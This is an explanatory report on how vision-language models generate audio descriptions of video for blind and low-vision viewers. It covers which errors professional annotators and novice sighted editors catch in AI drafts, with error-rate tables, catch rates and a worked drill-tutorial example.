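# Human review of AI-generated audio descriptions: which errors sighted reviewers catch and when review is worth its cost

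## How AI audio descriptions are made and reviewed

Audio description (AD) is spoken narration of the important visual information in a video, added for people who cannot see it. A narrator or synthetic voice tells the listener who appears, what they do, where the scene has moved to and what is written on screen. *Description of Visual Information*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, gives this example: "Pat opens a small box, looks at a diamond engagement ring, and cries". Without that description, a listener who hears the sobbing might well think Pat has had bad news.

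Describers work primarily for the blind and low-vision (BLV) audience. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) also lists older adults, children, people with ADHD or autism, and viewers who prefer to listen. Audio description developed in the theater, where Margaret Pfanstiehl started the first ongoing service in 1981, according to the *Description Key*, the guidelines of the Described and Captioned Media Program (DCMP). It reached television later that decade and regular cinema screenings in 1997. Most of what people upload to the web still has no description.

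### Fitting words into pauses

Inline description fits into the existing pauses in the soundtrack. For extended description, the player stops the video, plays the narration and then resumes. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.2.7 Extended Audio Description (Prerecorded) (Level AAA)* gives the example of a physics professor who talks fast while sketching on a whiteboard, then wipes the board and starts the next sketch, leaving no pause long enough to describe the drawings. Stopping the video makes time for the description but interrupts viewers who don't need it, so W3C suggests letting viewers turn the extended description off.

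*What, When, and How* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026) treats inline description as a set of linked choices about what to describe, when to speak and how to word it, because the descriptions have to share the same few seconds. Its example comes from the end of the film *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, where Lisbeth rides to Mikael's apartment with a present. Four things happen in a 9.5-second gap between lines of dialogue, which is too short to describe them all in full. The best solution leaves out the moment when she takes off her helmet and shortens the description of the last event.

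For review purposes, an omission is visual information that the audience needs and the description leaves out, so leaving out the helmet, which the audience doesn't need, is not a fault. Timing is also flexible. *REFRAMED* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a frame-by-frame record of film descriptions, that professional narration falls within about ten seconds of the thing it describes. The narration sometimes comes early on purpose, so that the listener already knows about a jacket, for example, when the characters start to discuss it.

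### From video file to AI draft

Writing descriptions by hand is slow, and legal requirements to describe video are growing, so developers have turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video and text as input and produce text. An AI draft is a description script that a VLM has generated and no person has yet changed. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) built GenAD, a pipeline that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce such drafts for volunteers who describe YouTube videos. An invented video will illustrate what can go wrong. In it, Marta stands at a workbench and explains how to change the bit of a corded drill.

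The software first cuts the video into scenes. It samples about two frames per second and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the frame shows. It then computes the cosine similarity of neighboring frames, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software starts a new scene when the similarity drops below 0.85, a threshold the developers chose by trial. When a fixed camera films a workbench, the frames can look so alike that the software puts unplugging the drill, loosening the old bit and inserting the new one in the same scene. The model may then describe only one of these steps. It can also miss a very quick movement that happens between two sampled frames.

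Next, a speech recognizer transcribes the soundtrack and timestamps each word. The transcript shows where the pauses are and supplies information the picture often lacks, especially names. Marta gives her name once, four seconds in, over music. If the recognizer misses it, she will probably be "a woman" for the rest of the draft. Film pipelines use additional sources to identify characters. The system Sterner and colleagues describe in *What, When, and How* adds named pictures of the characters' faces and labels for who is speaking, because video alone is not enough to name characters correctly. Rios and colleagues match faces to actors' portraits from the film database IMDb. A wrong match is worse than a missing name, since it credits one character with another's actions. If the recognizer misses speech, it leaves a false pause, and narration placed there will cover someone's words.

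The VLM then generates text for each scene. GenAD's prompt contains professional guidelines, the scene's transcript and the descriptions of earlier scenes, and the output includes timestamps and a label for inline or extended delivery. Hallucinations, which are descriptions of things the video does not show, mainly enter at this step. For example, Marta bends over the bench, and the draft reads "Marta puts on safety glasses", which is plausible in a workshop. Because earlier descriptions go into later prompts, the draft can have her take the glasses off two scenes later, and the second error makes the first look more credible. GenAD also draws on the uploader's text under the video, which the person editing the draft does not see, so some details do not come from the picture at all.

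The fourth step is to shorten the description to fit the available silence. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research project on inline description, uses a prompt that allows three words per second of silence, so a three-second pause holds nine words. "Marta unplugs the drill, then loosens the chuck with a key" has eleven. "Marta loosens the chuck with a key" has seven and fits, but a listener who copies her will have a hand on the chuck, the part that grips the bit, while the drill is still plugged in. The shorter version leaves out critical information, which is visual information that a description cannot get wrong without causing harm or defeating the purpose of the video, such as a dose, a warning or a step in a procedure.

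To limit what is lost in shortening, GenAD prompts a model for progressively shorter versions of a description that keep the critical details. If no version fits, a filter retains an extended description only if it conveys something necessary that the listener could not infer from the sound or from earlier scenes. But the filter is also a prompt to a model, so the same kind of system that wrote the draft determines whether a detail such as unplugging a drill is necessary. In the two-stage pipeline that Rios and colleagues adapted, a second language model condenses the first one's text to a word limit set by the length of the pause. This can improve the wording but leave in errors, such as glasses that aren't in the video.

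Last, a text-to-speech program voices the script. GenAD uses one voice for actions and another for on-screen text, because its advisers reported that blind listeners tire of hearing "text on screen" repeatedly. Word counts only approximate speaking time. A long name or a measurement takes longer to say than its word count suggests, so a line can run into the next stretch of dialogue or delay the following line. A wrong timestamp from the generation step also makes a line play at the wrong time. If "Marta unplugs the drill" plays after the sound of the key in the chuck, the description is accurate but too late to help somebody working along with her.

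### How professionals produce and check a description

Several people should work on a professional script. The describer watches the whole film before writing anything, and DCMP also recommends listening to it with the picture off to find the parts that don't make sense from sound alone. Brack estimates in *The Process of Adding Audio Description to a Video*, an overview for the American Council of the Blind, that a first draft takes 30 to 60 minutes for every five minutes of program, or 9 to 18 hours for a 90-minute film. The describers consulted by Gao, Fischer and colleagues (2024) in *Audio Description Generation in the Era of LLMs and VLMs* estimated that producing the description for a film of that length takes 35 to 40 hours. The two estimates come from different settings and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that at least half the work comes after the first draft.

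An editor reviews the draft for content and wording before the timing is checked. In the teams that Venugopalan and colleagues engaged to describe YouTube videos, the sighted writer aligned the script with the original soundtrack in audio editing software, adjusting phrasing and start times until each line fit within its pause. In a studio production, a narrator records the approved script, often without having seen the film, so false sentences are hard to catch at this stage. An engineer then places the lines and lowers the volume of the soundtrack beneath them.

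A blind quality-control specialist reviews the finished track, or a timed playback of it, by listening, as the audience will. In the Google teams, this specialist was paired with the writer and went through each video from end to end to judge whether the narration was clear and made sense without the picture. The specialist had to approve the narration. Brack notes that blind people can do every job in the process except the writing, which requires someone to look at the screen and choose what to describe.

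In *The audio description process*, a training lecture for describers, Reviers calls for quality control after every stage, because a mistake in the script is hard to fix after recording and mixing. Professionals do miss mistakes. Brack recalls a streaming service's own production in which the writer misunderstood one of the most important scenes and wrote a completely incorrect description. The service re-recorded the line after Brack reported it.

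### Where the sighted reviewer enters

Do and colleagues point out that volunteer platforms have no such chain. When a model writes the draft, a sighted reviewer may be the only person who checks it before it reaches the audience. The reviewer, who may be a novice volunteer or a professional describer, compares the description with the picture and corrects it. In RefineAD, the editing interface for GenAD, the reviewer comes in last, after the draft has timings and a voice. The video plays with the narration in place, above a timeline that shows dialogue, inline lines and extended lines in different colors. The reviewer can rewrite, delete or add lines, switch a line between inline and extended, move it in quarter-second steps, and either have the synthetic voice read the new text or record a human voice.

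A reviewer has all the powers of a describer, but starts from a finished draft rather than from the picture, which makes it easy to ask only whether each sentence is acceptable. Editors also tend to keep the draft's wording or framing, which is called anchoring. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the text shows what is missing, so the reviewer has to notice the plug in Marta's hand unprompted. A simple measure of success is the catch rate, the share of reviewers who corrected a given error in the draft they received. If twelve people review Marta's video and three delete the safety glasses from the description, the catch rate for that error is 25%.

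### What counts as a good description

Reviewers need a standard to check descriptions against, and DCMP's *Quality Description* provides one with five criteria. The breaches in the table are invented examples, all from Marta's video.

| Criterion | What DCMP asks for | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No errors in word selection, pronunciation, diction or enunciation | "Marta turns the key clockwise", when she turns it counterclockwise |
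| Prioritized | Content essential to learning and enjoyment comes first | The narrator describes her striped apron while she pulls out the plug |
| Consistent | Content and voice match the style, tone and pace of the program | A hushed, suspenseful voice announces the new drill bit in a brisk lesson |
| Appropriate | Suited to the audience, objective, simple and succinct | "Marta, evidently bored, effects the extraction of the bit" |
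| Equal | The description conveys the program's meaning and intention | Marta holds up a worn bit and shakes her head in warning; the narrator says only "Marta holds up a bit" |

The first criterion covers only the choice and delivery of words, so a mismatch with the picture violates it only as a poor choice of words. The longer *Description Key* adds a requirement to present information factually.

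A listener can catch some of these errors without help. They can hear the misplaced suspense, the pompous phrase about extraction and any narration that overlaps Marta's speech. The soundtrack occasionally exposes a false line too, as when the narrator says that Marta unplugged the drill and then the motor starts. But nothing in the audio shows that "Marta puts on safety glasses" is false, because the sentence is short, grammatical, well timed and plausible, and glasses make no noise. Rios and colleagues stress that people with sensory disabilities cannot independently verify an AI system's output. Venugopalan and colleagues want AI descriptions labeled as such for much the same reason, though a label does not show which sentence to doubt. Listeners may complain about a clumsy sentence, but the false line about the glasses will stay unless someone compares the description with the picture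 and notices that Marta is not wearing any.

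## Errors that professional describers find in AI descriptions

Rios and colleagues at the University of Zurich had two professional describers label every error they found in 1,440 film descriptions, a mix of human and AI work.

### An error count for films

The evaluation used eight films, five in German and five in Italian, with two appearing in both languages. SWISS TXT, a subsidiary of the Swiss public broadcaster, produced the original descriptions and supplied the annotators, one professional describer per language. Neither had worked on these films.

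For each language, the researchers took 80 groups of three consecutive descriptions from each of three sources: the original human script, a pipeline running on GPT-4o, and the same pipeline running on two much smaller open models from the Qwen family. Each annotator therefore judged 720 descriptions. The researchers grouped the descriptions because some faults, such as repetition, only show up in context. The annotators saw the groups in random order alongside the film clip. They did not know the source of any description, or that humans had written some of them.

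For each description, the annotator gave a rating of one to five stars and selected any of 24 error tags that applied. The tags cover content, language, coherence and characters. The annotators had guidelines with examples and a list of the characters with the actors' portraits. Both AI pipelines received the start and end times of the human descriptions, so the study tested the text of the AI descriptions but not their timing.

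| Source | Errors per description, Italian | Mean stars, Italian | Errors per description, German | Mean stars, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human script | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The Italian annotator never gave five stars, so that scale effectively had four points. The German mean for human scripts, 4.1, looks too low. The annotator gave one star to each of 32 sampled passages because they were translations of foreign dialogue, not descriptions. The researchers say they excluded these passages, but the star counts they publish without them average 4.5, and the mean is 4.1 only when the 32 are included. The real gap between human and AI work in German is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

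Some of the AI descriptions were good. In German, 40 of GPT-4o's 240 descriptions received four or five stars, while 72 received one star. In Italian, only six reached four stars, and 79 received one star.

Each language had only one annotator, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between German and Italian comes from the models and how much from one annotator being stricter. Some of it does seem to come from the models. Both pipelines first described the picture in English, and the Italian annotator tagged 21% of GPT-4o's descriptions for English phrasing, a tag the German annotator never used. One example in the guidelines is "Lei si rompe giù in lacrime", a word-for-word translation of "she breaks down in tears" that is unnatural in Italian.

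GPT-4o got an action wrong in 25% of its German descriptions and 26% of its Italian ones, compared with 2% and 3% for the human scripts. These rates per description are converted from the researchers' published figures, which give each tag's share of all errors. The two annotators' agreement here is striking because they differed greatly in how many errors they marked overall.

Rios and colleagues' figures show that grammar was the most common single tag for human describers' errors. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that human describers mostly make mistakes of grammar or fluency. Of the 27 errors in the German human scripts, nine were grammatical, but eleven were wrong actions, wrong objects or other inaccuracies. GPT-4o made those three kinds of error much more often, with 98 in its 240 German descriptions compared with 11 in the 208 human ones.

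The AI drafts were also vague. GPT-4o used generic words such as "someone" and "thing" about four times as often as the human describers in German, and nearly eight times as often in Italian. The Qwen pipeline's descriptions were also too long, running more than 40% longer than the human ones for the same pauses.

### Which errors cost the most stars

To see which errors matter most, the researchers calculated a star penalty for each one, meaning the average drop in rating when that error is present. In German, the largest penalty was for a missing name (1.91 stars), but there were only five cases. A wrong action lowered the rating by 1.73 stars, and a gap in the story between one description and the next lowered it by 1.56. In Italian, the largest penalties were for bad descriptions of characters (1.28), content unrelated to the clip (1.27) and actions credited to the wrong person (1.23).

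These figures don't isolate the effect of one error, because bad descriptions tend to have several. The median one-star description in Italian had four.

Missing on-screen text lowered ratings the least in both languages, by 0.57 stars in German and 0.32 in Italian. Rios and colleagues point out that the importance of such text depends on the plot. In a film it may only be a credit, but in a cooking video it may be the quantity of salt. Missing content in general also had one of the smallest penalties in German, at 0.77 stars. So a high rating is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

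### How consistent the annotators were

Each annotator judged ten groups per source twice, without anyone pointing out the repeats. Their star ratings held up well. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 in Italian and 0.80 in German. The error tags were less stable:

| Tag | Kappa, Italian | Kappa, German |
|---|---|---|
| English phrasing | 0.66 | – |
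| Action credited to the wrong person | 0.63 | – |
| Wrong object | – | 0.63 |
| Ungrammatical or not fluent | 0.56 | – |
| Wrong character | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Wrong action | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Missing name | 0.19 | – |
| Gap between descriptions | – | 0.04 |

A dash means that the tag came up too rarely in the repeated clips for an estimate.

The low figures for wrong actions are a concern because that is the most important error in the study. The published scores imply that the German annotator marked 21 wrong actions the first time and only nine of those again the second time. The Italian annotator repeated six of 13. On the second pass, they may have chosen a related tag, decided that the wording was close enough or missed the error. So even a professional with the clip, a checklist and no other task will not mark the same errors every time, and a single check by one person probably misses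 some.

### Scores for whole videos

Counting errors takes a lot of expert time, and many studies use scores instead. In *ADx3*, Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026) asked seven accessibility specialists to score AI descriptions of ten YouTube videos. The specialists' work includes teaching novice describers and designing accessible media. The videos ran from a minute and a half to five minutes and included film trailers, science lessons and tutorials on pickles, makeup and origami. The researchers ran the GenAD pipeline with three models and didn't tell the specialists which model had produced each description. Each specialist scored all three versions of every video, giving 210 evaluations.

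The criteria follow DCMP's five, with two more for delivery, but some of the definitions differ. "Accurate" here means factually correct, and "equal" means objective. These are the mean scores out of 5:

| Criterion | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| Prioritized | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.76 |
| Appropriate | 3.90 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Consistent | 4.03 | 4.31 | 4.27 |
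| Equal | 4.41 | 4.56 | 4.41 |
| Choice of inline or extended | 3.37 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Timing and placement | 3.69 | 3.79 | 3.97 |
| Overall | 3.78 | 4.01 | 4.05 |

The specialists did not score any human scripts, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated a professional's work. All three models did best on educational videos and worst on entertainment, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory because there were so few videos.

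Accuracy scores of 3.6 to 3.9 are less reassuring than they look next to the Zurich error rates, because each score covers a whole video and the scoring guide allows mistakes. A 4 allows "minor errors that don't mislead", a 3 allows "some noticeable errors", and a 2 is for several errors that mislead. A script with one dangerous error doesn't fit any of these well. If 19 of the 20 lines about Marta's drill are right and the other describes her changing the bit with the power on, the script can still fairly be called "mostly factually correct".

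Longer scripts are also more likely to contain an error. If each line independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of 20-line scripts will contain at least one wrong line.

Averaging across raters also hides low scores. If five specialists give a script 4 for accuracy, a sixth gives it 5 and a seventh, who has noticed several misleading errors, gives it 2, the mean is 3.86. The real accuracy scores varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 for every model, and Gemini's ranged from 1 to 5. A mean is useful for comparing models, but a reviewer can't use it to judge whether a particular video is safe to publish.

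In their comments, several specialists praised the drafts, and one wondered whether a person had written a particular track. They also recognized beginners' habits, such as describing too much and talking over important music. Some lines came "way too early", and others were hard to follow because they packed too much into a pause.

Do and colleagues then asked one of the specialists to edit four drafts, and some of the faults this revealed were omissions rather than false statements. For the pickle video, the AI draft listed cucumbers, garlic, dill and a pot of brine, then described a jar being filled and sealed. In the specialist's version, the listener lifts the jar out of its water bath with tongs, adds the ingredients in order and sets a wide funnel on top before pouring in the hot brine. The draft did not mention at this step that the brine is hot.

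In the origami video, the presenter picks up the finished dog to show it off and puts it down. The draft turned this into an instruction to lift the dog slightly and set it back down. It described the movement correctly, but a listener who is folding along would mistake it for another step. A reviewer has to consider the purpose of the gesture to catch this error.

### Objects and actions on television

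The Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, commissioned the University of Surrey to study AI descriptions of factual television. RNIB chose this material as low-risk, and it should be easier to describe than film drama because the pictures are simpler and someone is usually explaining them. The researchers compared three AI models with professional scripts on more than 160 short segments from BBC series, including *Gardeners' World*, *DIY SOS* and *Bargain Hunt*. RNIB's summary, *Exploring AI-generated audio description*, reports that the AI descriptions were fluent but often lacked accuracy and awareness of context. They commonly misidentified people and referred vaguely to objects, and some included too much detail for the time available. The summary does not quantify these findings.

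*Bridging the accessibility gap?*, a 2025 presentation by Braun, a member of the Surrey team, compares AI output with the BBC's own descriptions, using examples from *Bargain Hunt*, a show in which contestants buy antiques. In one clip, the BBC describer says "Thomas looks closely at the watch through a loupe." A system called AutoAD-Zero produced "He adjusts his glasses." Google's Gemini did better, describing a man in a blue blazer who inspects "a small metallic object with a chain". Nothing in that description is false, but it uses 22 words to the BBC's nine and omits the man's name, the watch and the loupe. A reviewer who has never seen a jeweler's loupe might not be able to supply the word, and might even accept AutoAD-Zero's description.

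In another clip, the BBC describer says only "A giant wooden spoon." AutoAD-Zero, which works in two steps like the Zurich pipelines, first described one man with a frisbee and another with a wooden spoon. There was no frisbee in the clip. The second step, which condenses the text, kept the frisbee and dropped the spoon, producing "Tom holds a frisbee and talks to Alex." The first step's text contained no names, so a reviewer would have to check Tom and Alex as well as the frisbee.

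AI models have trouble describing drama even when they are given plenty of supporting material. *The (Im)possibilities of AI for the production of audio description* (Ferwerda, 2025) presents the results of tests that the Dutch accessibility company Scribit.pro ran on AI descriptions of short films and public television between September 2024 and February 2025. The researcher, Wim den Herder, chose GPT-4o because it gave the best results in Dutch. For each scene of up to 15 seconds, he sent it 40 frames, along with the film script, a synopsis, the subtitles and pictures of the main characters labelled with their names.

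In one dramatic scene, the AI described a closing curtain as opening, which changed the entire story, according to the presentation. Ferwerda suggests that a model describes the most likely scenario, whereas art tends to depart from it. A curtain also passes through the same positions whether it is opening or closing, so only the order of the frames shows its direction. A reviewer who checks the description against a still image could also miss the error.

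The presentation also criticizes the descriptions for being fragmentary and not accounting for what the listener already knows. The professional writers who gave feedback thought rewriting such a draft would take longer than starting from scratch, but the specialist who edited the four ADx3 drafts found editing faster. This may be because the Dutch writers were judging descriptions of drama, while the ADx3 editor was working on short YouTube videos.

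### What it takes to find each error

The table below sorts the errors by what a reviewer has to do to find them. The percentages come from the Zurich evaluation and give the share of descriptions with each tag, first for German and then for Italian. The reviewer's tasks are an interpretation of the tags and the examples above.

| Error | What it looks like | GPT-4o | Human | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
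| Wrong action | "He walks", when he is running | 25% / 26% | 2% / 3% | Watch the clip in motion |
| Wrong object | A phone becomes a book | 11% / 7% | 1% / 1% | Watch the clip; know the subject if the object is a specialist one |
| Wrong character | The line names someone who isn't in the clip | 12% / 11% | under 1% / 1% | Watch the clip and know the cast |
| Action credited to the wrong person | "Lisa looks at Paul", when he is looking at her | under 1% / 15% | 0% / 2% | Watch the clip and know the cast |
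| Bad description of a character | "A person in a shirt", or the wrong hair color | 4% / 23% | 0% / 2% | Read the script for vague wording; watch the clip for mistakes |
| Missing name | "A man", for someone the listener already knows | 1% / 18% | 0% / 5% | Know the film up to that point |
| Unrelated content | The line has nothing to do with the clip | 0% / 14% | 0% / 0% | Watch the clip |
| Other inaccuracy | Safety glasses that nobody is wearing | 5% / 5% | 2% / 1% | Watch the clip |
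| Missing or vague content | "She holds an object" | 5% / 10% | under 1% / 3% | Watch the clip, ideally before reading the line; know the whole film or the subject |
| Missing on-screen text | Nobody reads out "5 years earlier" | 2% / 5% | 0% / 2% | Watch the clip |
| Gap between descriptions | Paul stands by the car, then closes its door and leans back | 8% / 7% | 0% / under 1% | Read the lines in order, then watch the clip |
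| Irrelevant detail | A background object that plays no part in the story | 9% / 8% | under 1% / 2% | Know the whole film |
| Repeats the soundtrack | "The phone is ringing" | 5% / 8% | 0% / 1% | Listen to the video |
| Poor grammar or phrasing | A typo or an awkward sentence | 12% / 40% | 4% / 8% | Read the script |
| Bad timing | A cooking step comes too early | No figure | No figure | Play the video with the narration |

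Proofreading alone misses many errors. Language and style problems account for 12% of the errors tagged in GPT-4o's German descriptions and 29% in its Italian ones. A careful reader of the script could also catch some repetition, vague wording and opinionated phrases, but finding most of the other errors requires watching the video.

Even watching the clip is not always enough to judge a description. The Zurich annotators saw only short extracts, so they had to guess at anything that depended on the rest of the film. This affects the figure for missing names in Italian, which often drops the subject of a sentence. A viewer who had followed the story would know who was meant, but an annotator who saw only the extract might not. A detail that seems irrelevant in a ten-second clip may also matter later in the film.

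These percentages also come from describers whose only task was to find errors, and who had a checklist and the actors' portraits to help them. A volunteer who opens a draft to improve it has neither, and is thinking about wording and timing as well. The figures are best read as a rough guide to how common errors are, and ordinary reviewers may well find fewer of them.

### Newer models

Newer versions had already replaced the models in the Zurich study by the time it came out, and there is much less expert evidence on their successors. Scribit.pro repeated its own test a year later on two of the same productions and published the results as *Comparison of audio description by ChatGPT4o versus ChatGPT5.2* (2026). The comparison is small and informal, has no error counts, and comes from a company that sells audio description, but it shows what changed between two models given the same films.

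One production is an episode of *Rintje*, a stop-motion children's series about a dog. Rintje secretly eats a boiled egg, then puts the empty shell upside down in an egg cup to trick his grandmother. GPT-4o repeated itself, invented a conversation and missed the moment when Rintje falls asleep, but it did mention that he secretly ate the egg. GPT-5.2 identified the characters and described separate actions better, which made the episode easier to follow. But it described Rintje discovering an empty egg that his mother had just been handling, so a listener could easily conclude that she ate it and miss the joke. Neither model mentioned the upside-down shell. To fix this, a reviewer would need to know what happened earlier and see why it matters.

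The result was reversed for *Der Kaiser*, a short fiction film about a boy called Kai. GPT-5.2 wrote richer and more varied sentences than GPT-4o, which Scribit.pro found more pleasant to listen to, but it was worse at identifying people. It kept calling Kai's mother "a woman" and named his father only later. It also left out the prison setting and mistook a buttock for a pregnant belly. Scribit.pro adds that another run with the same prompt could turn out better or worse, so these observations are about two particular drafts.

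Larger studies of newer models use other methods. *REFRAMED*, by Sterner and colleagues, found that current systems fall far short of expert describers on films, but it measured this by automatically comparing their descriptions with professional scripts. Venugopalan and colleagues had sighted raters score descriptions of YouTube videos, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the human scripts on accuracy. They also tested the later Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 models, but only with automatic measures, several of which use another AI model as the judge. Nobody in that study marked errors line by line, so its averages have the same weakness as the ADx3 scores.

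The *Der Kaiser* test suggests that better writing may make errors harder for reviewers to notice. Clumsy, repetitive sentences are a sign that something may be wrong with a draft, and GPT-5.2 produced fewer of them while still misreading what was on the screen.

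## What sighted editors correct and what they miss

Novices who edit AI drafts delete a lot of repetition and often restore an obvious missing instruction, but most of them leave small factual errors uncorrected. The best evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who logged the changes that 30 first-time describers made to good and poor AI drafts. The researchers followed only a few errors from draft to finished description, so their results show what kinds of error novices miss but not what share of all errors they catch.

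### Thirty novices and two kinds of draft

Do and colleagues recruited the participants, aged 22 to 35, on a university campus and paid each $150. About half had never interacted with blind or low-vision users. Before the session they received description guidelines and two half-hour recordings of a professional describer at work, which is probably more preparation than many volunteers get.

The five YouTube videos, each about two minutes long, were a recipe for vegetable fritters, a recipe for potato balls, a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, a neuroscience lesson and an origami tutorial. Each participant described one video from scratch and edited draft descriptions of the other four. Two drafts were unguided, made with a prompt that was little more than "describe the scene". The other two were guided, made with the full GenAD pipeline and its professional guidelines. Participants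 saw the two kinds labeled only as version A and version B.

A professional describer who looked at samples judged that an editor could correct the guided drafts in place. The unguided drafts had so many overlapping descriptions that rating them individually was impractical. For the neuroscience lesson, the unguided draft had 63 descriptions, 54 of which paused the video, compared with 12 in the guided draft. The describer thought an editor would probably have to delete all the unguided descriptions and start again.

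Participants wrote descriptions from scratch only for the two recipe videos, because the researchers expected the others to take too long. The study therefore has no descriptions of *Tangled*, the neuron or the origami that these novices wrote without a draft.

### Time and workload

The table gives mean times in minutes and mean workload scores from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The easier videos are the recipes and *Tangled*.

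| Starting point | Time, easier videos | Time, harder videos | Workload, easier videos | Workload, harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 38.4 | – | 42 | – |
| Unguided draft | 30.0 | 31.9 | 37 | 45 |
| Guided draft | 14.0 | 13.9 | 29 | 33 |

Guided drafts took less than half as long to edit as unguided ones, and this result is solid. The advantage of an unguided draft over a blank page is less certain. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the draft can only help. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives about 0.06. On workload, only guided drafts differed reliably from the blank page.

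Times for guided drafts averaged 14 minutes but varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly ten minutes. Of the 30 participants, 23 preferred having a draft to writing from scratch, though four said that a bad draft could make more work than no draft.

The editors spent no longer on the guided drafts of the harder videos than on those of the easier ones. If they had checked every detail, the harder videos should have taken longer, because a neuron diagram or a sequence of folds takes more checking than a recipe with on-screen instructions. The two false statements that nearly everyone missed were both in the harder videos.

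### What the editors changed

Deletion was by far the most common change to the unguided drafts. Editors made 664 deletions in 57 sessions with unguided drafts and 55 deletions in 55 sessions with guided drafts. Several editors often deleted the same description, and these totals count each deletion separately.

| Reason for deletion | Unguided drafts | Guided drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats another description | 549 (83%) | 45 (82%) |
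| Repeats the soundtrack | 61 (9%) | 3 (5%) |
| Not useful | 35 (5%) | 7 (13%) |
| False | 19 (3%) | 0 |

The neuroscience lesson accounts for 423 of the 664, so the total reflects one very bad draft more than editing in general. All 19 deletions of false descriptions came from the unguided origami draft. One deleted line described both corners folding in to make a rectangle, but the presenter opens the fold and collapses it inward.

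Despite the zero for guided drafts, they may have contained false statements, and editors may have corrected some of them. The drafts came from GPT-4o, and Rios and colleagues found substantially more errors in that model's film descriptions than in human ones, including misrepresented or invented events. Editors can also correct a false statement by rewriting it. About a third of the text changes to guided drafts were major rewrites, but that category combines factual corrections with any other substantial change in content, so the published counts don't show how many factual errors the editors corrected.

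Some of the labels may also be wrong. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first classified the reason for each deletion, and two researchers then checked its answer against the video. Like the participants, the researchers were reviewing an AI's first attempt, and they may have accepted it too readily.

Apart from deletions, many of the editors' changes were useful. In *Tangled*, they added actions that the unguided draft had left out, such as "He slips through the window and shuts it behind him". Of the 108 new descriptions they added to unguided drafts, 93 were in that clip. One editor moved "1 egg" ten seconds earlier because it had played after the egg was in the batter. Do and colleagues classified nearly nine in ten timing changes as bringing a line closer to the event it describes. Other editors merged short descriptions to stop the synthetic voices from constantly alternating, which participants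 found distracting.

With guided drafts, the editors changed much less. They inserted only ten new descriptions across all 55 sessions, and only three of these contained new information. Rewording was more common. 22 participants changed the text of at least one description, so as many as eight may not have changed any of the wording in their guided drafts.

The researchers also calculated how much of each draft editors kept. Each description received a retention score from 0 to 1, with wording and timing weighted at 45% each, and delivery (inline or extended) and voice at 5% each. The overall AI share, an average weighted by word count, was 93% for guided drafts and 67% for unguided ones. Deleted descriptions scored zero, and new ones counted entirely as the editor's work.

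A low AI share shows that someone edited a lot, but not that they edited well. Suppose the script for Marta's drill has 20 lines of equal length. Deleting the false line about safety glasses lowers the AI share to 95%, and so does deleting the line in which she unplugs the drill. Changing "clockwise" to "counterclockwise" leaves the share above 99%, even if that word determines whether the listener can loosen the bit.

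### Four errors from draft to finished description

Do and colleagues report correction counts for two missing instructions and two false details. The 95% intervals below, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, show the range of underlying rates consistent with those counts. The third row is a comparison group that had no draft to correct.

| What was wrong | Who worked on it | Got it right | 95% interval |
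|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2 tsp baking powder" missing | Editors of the guided draft | 5 of 8 | 31–86% |
| "1/2 tsp baking powder" missing | Editors of the unguided draft | 1 of 6 | 3–56% |
| No draft | People writing from scratch | 14 of 16 | 64–97% |
| "1/2 tbs oil" missing | Editors of the unguided draft | 3 of 6 | 19–81% |
| Paper turned "45 degrees" instead of 90 | Editors of the guided draft | 1 of 13 | 1–33% |
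| Circle on the wrong part of a neuron | Editors of the guided draft | 2 of 15 revised it | 4–38% |

The baking powder appears prominently on screen in the fritters video, but both drafts left it out. Most people who started from a blank page included it, compared with six of the 14 who edited one of the drafts. If drafts made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). This is only one ingredient in one video, and the groups were made up of different people, but it is the clearest sign in the study that a draft can make an omission more likely.

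In the origami video, the guided draft's instruction was to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the presenter turns it 90 degrees. A listener folding along would have the paper at the wrong angle for the next step. Only one of 13 editors changed the number.

The neuron error is harder to score. The draft placed a black circle "around the yellow center of the neuron", but in the lesson the circle is around the center of the dendritic section, the branching part that receives signals. The professional describer noticed the mistake and wrote "around the root ball of the neuron". Two of the 15 editors revised the line, and Do and colleagues do not say whether either got it right. One removed the word "center", which drops the false detail but leaves the location vague. The other wrote "center of the yellow body of the neuron". The draft elsewhere describes the dendrites as highlighted in yellow, so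 this version seems to put the circle in the right place, although "body" could confuse a student who knows that the cell body is a specific part of a neuron. If only the second revision counts as a catch, the catch rate is one in 15, or 7%, with an interval of 1% to 30%.

The small samples also make it hard to estimate how much a second or third reviewer would help. If one novice in 13 catches the wrong angle and reviewers work independently, all five reviewers in a group would miss it 67% of the time. If the true catch rate is 33%, the top of the interval, all five would miss it only 13% of the time. The data are compatible with both rates, and reviewers who have trouble seeing the same kinds of errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

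Agreement among editors is also weak evidence that a line is correct. In the neuroscience draft, 13 of 15 editors left an accurate description of the label "AXON HILLOCK" unchanged, and the same number left the misplaced circle uncorrected.

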